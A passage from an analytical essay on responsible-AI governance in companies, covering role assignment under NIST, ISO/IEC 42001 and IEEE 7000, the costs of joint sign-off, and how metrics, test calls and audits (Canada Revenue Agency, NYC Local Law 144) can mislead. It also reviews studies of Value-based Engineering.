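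Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, directly studied product managers, the people whom ethics staff had tried to persuade. They interviewed 25 in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product management and related jobs in several countries. About 77% of respondents said it was unclear what "responsibility" meant in the use of generative AI, and 37% lacked incentives to act responsibly. About 80% had taken at least one responsible step, most often to protect private data. Only 25% had audited an AI tool, and 14% had deliberately tried to make one misbehave.

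Some of the product managers, usually in larger companies, assumed that other teams had already dealt with the matter. One said he trusted that his colleagues had approved a tool before it reached him. In the earlier studies, however, engineers and ethics staff regarded product managers as the decision-makers. Apparently, a company's ethics team and product manager can each rely on the other to decide. Requiring both to sign off would reveal this misunderstanding before launch.

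Smith and colleagues also found that responsible practices were more common where leaders were committed to them and the company had written principles or policies. The odds that someone had tried to make an AI tool misbehave were about 14 times as high where the company had a policy on generative AI. The increase in the share of people who did so is smaller than the increase in the odds. For example, if 5% did so without a policy, the same ratio would give 43% with one, or about nine times as many. The survey cannot show that the policies caused the difference, because a company that cares about safety is likely both to write a policy and to test its tools.

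Other recent evidence is similar but weaker. In interviews for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), some professionals said that departments did not want responsibility for AI compliance and thought another department should have it. Compliance teams were often cut off from the people who ran the systems. In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) used public documents to examine Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. He argues that competition can leave the official structures for ethical oversight in place but take away their influence, for example because reviewers can only advise or have too little time. All four companies had faced public disputes over how they governed AI, so the study cannot show how common the problem is.

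On this evidence, a company is more likely today than in 2019 to have a responsible AI policy and someone whose job is to apply it. It is much less certain that this person can delay a launch, so anyone judging a company should ask for an example of a launch that person delayed, as well as their job title.

### How NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 assign the duties

Companies that do not use IEEE 7000 often rely on one of two more general documents, both published in 2023. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies and procedures an organisation uses to govern its use of AI. An outside auditor can certify that a company meets the requirements.

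| | NIST's framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | IEEE 7000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top management | Takes responsibility for decisions about AI risks | Sets an AI policy, provides resources and assigns responsibilities and authority | Ranks the values together with stakeholders |
| Other roles | The company documents who does what and how they communicate | Someone ensures that the management system meets the standard, and someone reports to top management on how well it works | A Value Lead mediates within the project team |
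| Main object | The risks of an AI system | The organisation's management of AI | The values that a particular product affects |

NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and IEEE 7000 all make top management responsible, but they leave different gaps. NIST's framework calls for clear roles but does not specify which jobs a company should create. This makes it easy to adapt, and Deng and colleagues cite studies in which companies build it into their own procedures. ISO/IEC 42001 is firmer, because an auditor can ask who holds each responsibility and look for evidence. Its list of controls also includes a process for reporting concerns about AI systems. IEEE 7000 does the most to connect a decision with a particular value.

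None of them would by itself require the head of customer service to sign the change to the assistant. A company could document its roles, pass an audit and still let engineers alter the hand-over setting on their own, if its documents allow it. The shop can use its table of roles to fill in what NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 leave open, and should then add a rule stating which changes need a joint decision.

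### A central team or the product teams

A company can give responsibility for ethics to a central team or to the teams that build the products. Some technology and consulting firms have central teams for AI governance. According to *Making the Right Thing* (2025), these teams choose which AI ideas to pursue, find staff for the projects, check legal compliance and support development.

The best argument for a central team is that its members' promotions do not depend on a particular launch. One product manager told Smith and colleagues that promotions in her field were closely tied to shipping products. It is hard to expect someone in that position to delay her own product. A central team can also apply the same standard to every product and build up knowledge that a single product team would rarely need. That knowledge matters because Deng and colleagues found that even people with responsible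 AI duties often lack the necessary training. If the team helps choose among ideas at the start, it can also reject a bad one before anyone has spent much money on it.

The best argument against it came from a director at a large technology company whom Ali and colleagues interviewed. He had never consulted the fairness team and considered it impossible for small teams to "keep on auditing the entirety of products". Five reviewers who each need a day for one change can review only about 100 a month, while a large company may make thousands. The director also said that his company was well managed and that ethical issues rarely surfaced there. But academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms, so his own teams' checks do not seem to have been enough.

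Product teams know their product best and can act early, while changes are still easy to make. They also control the timetable, so they do not have to persuade anyone else to make room for the work. But they have to judge their own work under pressure to finish it, and a team of engineers may know very little about the help line.

A mixture of the two seems better than either alone. The product team should be responsible for meeting its requirements and decide most changes itself, but a change that affects an entry in the Value Register needs the joint signature. A small central team keeps the register, trains the Value Leads and takes part in decisions only where failure could do serious harm. It can also check a random sample of the changes that product teams considered harmless.

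The central team also needs the power to stop a release. After their interviews, Rakova and colleagues held a workshop at which several groups wanted many people, from individual employees to board members, to have a veto over an AI system that nobody could overrule. The participants already cared about responsible AI, so their support for this is not surprising. If hundreds of people had an absolute veto, the company might release very little. It seems more practical to give the veto to one named person in the central team and limit it to releases that fail a written condition. Only the executive who signed for the value should be able to overrule that person, and only in writing.

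This arrangement is too elaborate for a company with 20 employees. Deng and colleagues note that start-ups, being short of time and money, find responsible AI work harder to support than large companies do. A start-up could manage with one page listing its values, thresholds and signatories, and a rule that whoever answers customers' complaints must agree before the assistant's behaviour changes.

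### What it costs

Joint decisions take time. If deciding on the change to the assistant takes five people six hours each, at €60 an hour, the decision costs €1,800, and 20 such decisions a year cost €36,000. A shop that already employs 36 people on its help line can afford this.

The delay may matter more. If the support staff's forecast is right, the new setting would help ten customers an hour who now wait for a person. During a four-week trial with 10% of customers, about 3,500 customers outside the trial would miss this benefit. A company should therefore not put every small change through the full procedure, and it should end a trial early if the results are clear.

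Introducing the whole method takes far more effort than a single decision. The chief technical officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform that offers young people training and work, estimated that Value-based Engineering would bring an "80–85% change in terms of how you design a system". He said this in a 2021 interview with Spiekermann, reported by Spiekermann and Winkler, and added that he would definitely use the method again because it served the people affected by the system instead of just the ideas of its founders.

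The figure is one person's impression, given to a developer of the method, and does not mean that a system costs 80% more. Still, it suggests that a company cannot simply add Value-based Engineering to its usual way of working. Spiekermann and Winkler warn that companies with an existing product must be prepared to invest heavily, because the analysis often leads to a different architecture. A company may also have to give up a preferred supplier that refuses access to its systems and build the missing part itself.

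Spiekermann and Winkler concede that not every investor will want to pay for this method, but they argue that it leads to more sustained investments. In their case studies, it uncovered many more product ideas and about ten times as many possible harms as ordinary development did. That is encouraging, but a longer list of possible harms takes longer to work through, and it does not show how many harms the companies later prevented.

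A manager who needs money for the method can start with one product and a few requirements, and record what they cost and what they prevent. In the shop's case, she could show investors that the joint decision kept the company from cutting four jobs it still needed. Some investors may find this convincing, since rehiring and losing customers also cost money. This financial argument will not work for every requirement. If a requirement costs more than it will ever bring in, such as a telephone line for the few customers who cannot use the website, the executives have to tell investors so and defend the expense as necessary to serve those customers.

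## Checking that the measures work

Technical and organisational measures need different tests because they fail in different ways. Engineers can test a help button before each release, and it will probably keep working until the next one. Staffing and honesty can lapse on any day, even if the code doesn't change. A manager can leave two sick agents' shifts unfilled, email staff to stop offering refunds, or sign a contract to sell customers' chats.

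An AI assistant needs testing more often than most software, because its supplier may update the model between the company's releases. Engineers can automate many of these tests and run them every night. It takes much more work to find out whether staff are giving the refunds they should.

Staffing can slip quickly, as it did at Canada's tax authority, the Canada Revenue Agency. The agency did not change its service standard, which was to answer 65% of calls within 15 minutes. But in the year to March 2025, the number of agents fell by 22% while calls rose by 30%. The share answered in time dropped from 49% to 18%, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025). In June 2025 it was 5%.

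The table suggests checks for the online shop. The figures and intervals are illustrative.

| Requirement | Check | When |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant passes on every customer who asks for a person | 200 automated requests in different wordings | Before each release and every week |
| Customers reach a person within three minutes | Call records for each opening hour | Every week |
| Agents give correct answers | Test calls and a sample of recorded calls | Every month |
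| Agents settle justified claims up to €500 at once | A sample of refund requests, including refused ones | Every month |
| The shop uses chats only as it told customers | An unannounced look at contracts and data exports | Twice a year |

Someone outside the department concerned should carry out the last three checks. Spain's customer service law goes further and requires an accredited auditor.

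### How a metric misleads

Suppose 1,000 customers contact the shop's assistant in a week, and 700 of these contacts end without a hand-over. The containment rate is 70%, but if 200 of those 700 customers gave up or came back later, the assistant solved only 500 problems. A manager who looks only at the containment rate may assume it solved 700.

The shop could even raise its containment rate by making its service worse. If engineers hid the option to ask for a person and 100 more customers gave up, the rate would rise to 80%, but the assistant would still solve only 500 problems.

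The Canada Revenue Agency would have had a similar problem if it had measured containment. In 2023–24 it received 24.8 million calls, and about 50% ended without the caller reaching an agent. The next year it received 32.2 million, and 68% ended that way. By that measure, the service would have improved greatly, even though 7.6 million callers hung up in the second year and the phone system sent 8.6 million calls to automated services without offering an agent.

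The agency's older target had a similar flaw. In 2017 the agency aimed to answer 80% of calls within two minutes, and it met the target by blocking a large number of calls. Blocked callers got a busy signal or a message telling them to use the website or try again later.

Its satisfaction figure was also too high. The agency reported that 77% of callers were satisfied, but it had surveyed callers on fewer than 2% of answered calls and had not surveyed anyone who failed to reach an agent. Complaints about the service rose by 145% in three years.

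Four other measures would tell the shop more:

- repeat contacts: the share of customers who come back with the same problem within seven days. The shop has to link its chat and phone records, or a customer who gives up on the chat and phones instead will look like a success followed by a new problem.
- complaints upheld: the complaints that someone outside the department finds justified. The total number of complaints is less useful, because it also falls when the complaint form is hard to find.
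- waits by hour: the service level for each opening hour. Canadian callers waited 31 minutes on average, but about 12% waited more than an hour.
- refunds staff were able to grant: among customers entitled to a refund, the share who got it from the first agent they reached.

These measures still miss customers who gave up and never came back. The shop can look for them by asking a random sample of everyone who contacted it whether their problem was solved. With 400 replies, the result would be accurate to within about five percentage points, though customers who gave up may be less willing to reply.

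Staff will respond to whichever measures affect their pay or appraisal. At the Canadian agency, handling time and keeping to the work schedule made up 45% of an agent's performance score, while accurate and complete answers made up 9%. An agent could therefore score fairly well by ending difficult calls quickly with a wrong answer.

### How many test calls

Call records show how long a customer waited, but not whether the answer was right. The company can check answers by having someone pose as a customer and ask a question with a known answer. Test calls also let outsiders, such as regulators and consumer groups, measure waits without access to the company's records.

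Suppose exactly 5% of calls to a help line are answered late. The chance that one test call is answered in time is then 0.95, and the chance of 59 in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. So if all 59 are answered in time, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of calls are answered late. When every test succeeds, dividing three by the number of tests gives approximately this upper limit on the failure rate. It is about 5% for 59 calls and 1.5% for the 200 automated requests in the table. If one call is answered late, the tester needs 93 calls in total to reach the same conclusion, and if two are, 124.

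The test works only if the calls are spread at random over opening hours. Fifty-nine good results on quiet Tuesday afternoons don't show whether customers get through on Monday mornings. Random timing also gives a quiet hour the same weight as a busy one, so to estimate the share of customers who get through in time, the tester should call more often during busy hours.

With nine people on duty, the shop answers 96% of calls within three minutes, which meets its 95% target. But the chance that it answers all 59 test calls in time is only about 9%, so it would usually fail the test. One to six late calls therefore leave open whether the company broke its promise. Seven or more would be good evidence that it did, because a help line that just met the target would have that many less than 3% of the time.

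For waiting times, a company should rely mainly on its own records, which cover every call, and use a few test calls to check that the records are right. The Canadian auditors waited about 33 minutes on average in their test calls to the general lines, close to the 31 minutes in the agency's records for the previous financial year. Test calls are more useful for finding mistakes that should almost never happen, such as wrong safety advice.

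### What the Canadian auditors heard

The auditors made 167 test calls between February and May 2025, all with general tax questions. On the general enquiry lines, agents accurately answered 17% of questions about individual taxes, 56% about benefits and 54% about business taxes.

The agency had reported accuracy and quality rates of over 87%. The gap is so large partly because the two figures describe different calls. Only about a fifth of the calls that agents answer are general, and the rest concern the caller's own account. In a sample of recorded calls about individual taxes, the Office of the Auditor General of Canada found that agents answered 93% of account questions accurately, compared with 50% of general ones. With that mix of calls, the overall rate would be about 84%, which sounds acceptable but hides the poor accuracy on general questions. A company should report accuracy separately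 for each kind of question.

The 17% should not be taken as the accuracy of the whole service, and the 50% is imprecise because the sample contained only 51 calls about individual taxes, perhaps ten of them general. But either figure is bad enough to justify retraining the agents.

The agency spent over 130,000 hours evaluating more than 132,000 calls in 2024–25. Only 2,200 hours of coaching, feedback or training followed, less than half an hour per agent. The auditors found that when an evaluator noticed a wrong answer, nobody corrected it with the caller. A company should decide in advance what it will do after a bad result, as the online shop did when it set a trigger for reversing a change.

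The auditors also asked the agency's chatbot, Charlie, six tax questions, and it got two right. Other publicly available AI tools got five right. Charlie was a rule-based program, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025), so its score is little evidence of how modern assistants perform. Six questions are too few for a ranking, but the other tools did well enough that a company should test its AI and its staff on the same questions before assuming that a person gives better answers.

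The agency has since turned to generative AI. In October 2025 it told a parliamentary committee that its new chatbot would soon cover more than 18,000 of its web pages, up from 6,000 (Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025)). This should let the chatbot answer more questions, but only another test can show whether the answers are correct.

### A rule that few visibly followed

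New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor check it every year for racial and sex bias, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits, which covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies.

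These numbers do not show that 95% of employers broke the law, which applies only if the software replaces or substantially assists a human decision. Employers judge for themselves whether it does. If two employers use the same software, the law may require only the one that gives its score more weight than any other factor to publish an audit. Other employers may not use such software, or may send their notices by email. *Null Compliance* is named for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

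The city was also poorly placed to tell whether employers were following the law. New York State's comptroller examined the city's enforcement up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary. The city relied on complaints, but when state auditors made test calls about hiring tools to its 311 hotline, 75% were misrouted and never reached the responsible department, so a lack of complaints did not show that employers were complying.

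City staff reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. DLA Piper adds that the city staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, so enforcement may have improved since.

Even a correctly published audit may not reveal much. It must report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum. Gerchick and colleagues found that most audits reported no ratio below 0.8, although many tools could fall below it if the audits included applicants whose race or sex was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 50 of the 100 men and 42 of the 100 women who stated their sex,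 a ratio of 0.84. If it also rejected 20 women who did not state their sex, the true rate for women is 35% (42 of 120), and the ratio falls to 0.7.

A company can have the same problem with its own rules. If each product team decides whether a change affects the Value Register, a missing entry may mean the change was harmless or that the team forgot to record it. The company can avoid this by requiring a signed line for every change, even if the line only explains why no customer is affected. The central team can then draw its random sample from these lines.

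The company should also test its complaints process by submitting an invented complaint and seeing where it ends up. It can test its inspectors by having two of them review the same 30 cases separately. If one finds a single problem and the other finds 17, at least one of them needs better instructions.

### Whether Value-based Engineering works

Checks like these can show whether a company meets its requirements, but not whether Value-based Engineering helped it choose the right ones. The method's developers compared it with ordinary product planning in *The Power of Ethics* (Bednar and Spiekermann, 2023). They had 71 master's students plan one of three products: a food-delivery app, a smart teddy bear or the telemedicine service described earlier. The students first drew up a product roadmap, a plan of features based on technology, competition and customers' presumed needs. Some weeks later,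 they answered the method's three moral questions about the same product.

The table gives averages for the 36 students who worked alone and the 18 teams that analysed the telemedicine service. The last column counts only ideas that a participant had not already mentioned.

| | Product roadmap | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harms | 0 | 10.0 |
| Ideas about values | 5.4 | 17.8 |
| Groups of people affected | 2.3 | 4.9 |
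| Kinds of value covered, such as social or economic | 2.1 | 4.3 |

Spiekermann and Winkler based their claim of ten times as many harms on a 2021 working paper that appears to be an earlier version of this study. In the published version, the roadmaps contained no harms, so a ratio can't be calculated. The moral questions produced about ten more harms per participant than the roadmaps did.

The comparison also favours the method because only the moral questions prompted participants to list harms. People asked for harms will list more of them than people asked to plan features. A fairer comparison would give another group the same time and ask them only what could go wrong. All participants also did the roadmap first, so they had already spent time thinking about the product when they reached the moral questions. Bednar and Spiekermann acknowledge the problems with the fixed order and with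 using students. They did not count repeated ideas, which works against the method and may offset some of its advantage.

None of the 54 students and teams in the study wrote down a possible harm until someone asked, which is still a useful warning for companies that plan only with roadmaps. The three moral questions also seem to complement each other. The question about consequences produced the most ideas, but the question about character drew out 44 of the 47 virtues mentioned, including courage, which might suffer in children who always have a digital companion.

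However, only about 1% of the value ideas that the moral questions produced concerned the environment. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reports this gap too, but it seems to draw on the same 71 students, so it does not count as separate evidence. It also compares the students' ideas with 11 themes common in published AI guidelines. The only themes the students missed were the environment for the telemedicine service and transparency for the teddy bear.

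That is a good result, but it comes from pooling the ideas of at least 12 people per product. A project team of four might miss more values. The team could fill the gaps by going through a standard list after answering the open questions.

*The Value of Gen-AI Conversations*, the 2025 study of a career-counselling chatbot, looks at a product in use. Its four authors, including Spiekermann, had records of 16,908 sessions from February and March 2024. They selected 187 in which users mentioned something sensitive, such as an illness or money trouble, and examined the chatbot's 593 answers. They identified nine core values and 32 ways the answers fell short of them.

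Some of these failures would be hard to predict in a planning meeting. For example, the chatbot suggested teaching to someone who had said they no longer wanted to teach, and addressed an adolescent as "Dear Sir". The most common failures were lapses in attentiveness, such as forgetting what the user had said, and affected about 26% of answers. Problems with clarity affected about 6%.

The percentages apply only to the sensitive conversations, and current models probably forget less than a model from early 2024. The judgements were also partly subjective. The researchers first noted 1,034 problems and kept 585 after discussing them. Each coder read a different part of the material, so the study cannot show how often two coders would have agreed.

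The study is good evidence that the method's vocabulary can help a company find problems in real conversations. But the researchers applied it after the chatbot's launch and did not set out to measure whether fixing the problems helped users. A company with such a chatbot could measure this next by changing the software and having people rate old and new answers without knowing which is which.

Neither the planning study nor the chatbot study shows that products made with Value-based Engineering cause less harm. A company that lists ten harms and prevents two may do less good than one that lists three and prevents them all.

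Spiekermann co-wrote all three papers, and Bednar was her doctoral student. The researchers describe their procedure in detail, but they chose what to compare and how to classify the answers. A replication by researchers with no stake in the method would therefore be more informative than another study by the same group.

A large company could help to test whether Value-based Engineering works better than simply discussing what could go wrong. If it plans 40 new features in a year, it could choose 20 at random for Value-based Engineering and have the teams building the other 20 spend the same number of hours on discussion. Six months after each launch, people who do not know which method each team used would count repeat contacts and upheld complaints per 1,000 customers. Forty features might be too few to detect a small difference, but several companies could pool their results. If the two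 groups did equally well, companies could choose the discussion, which is simpler.
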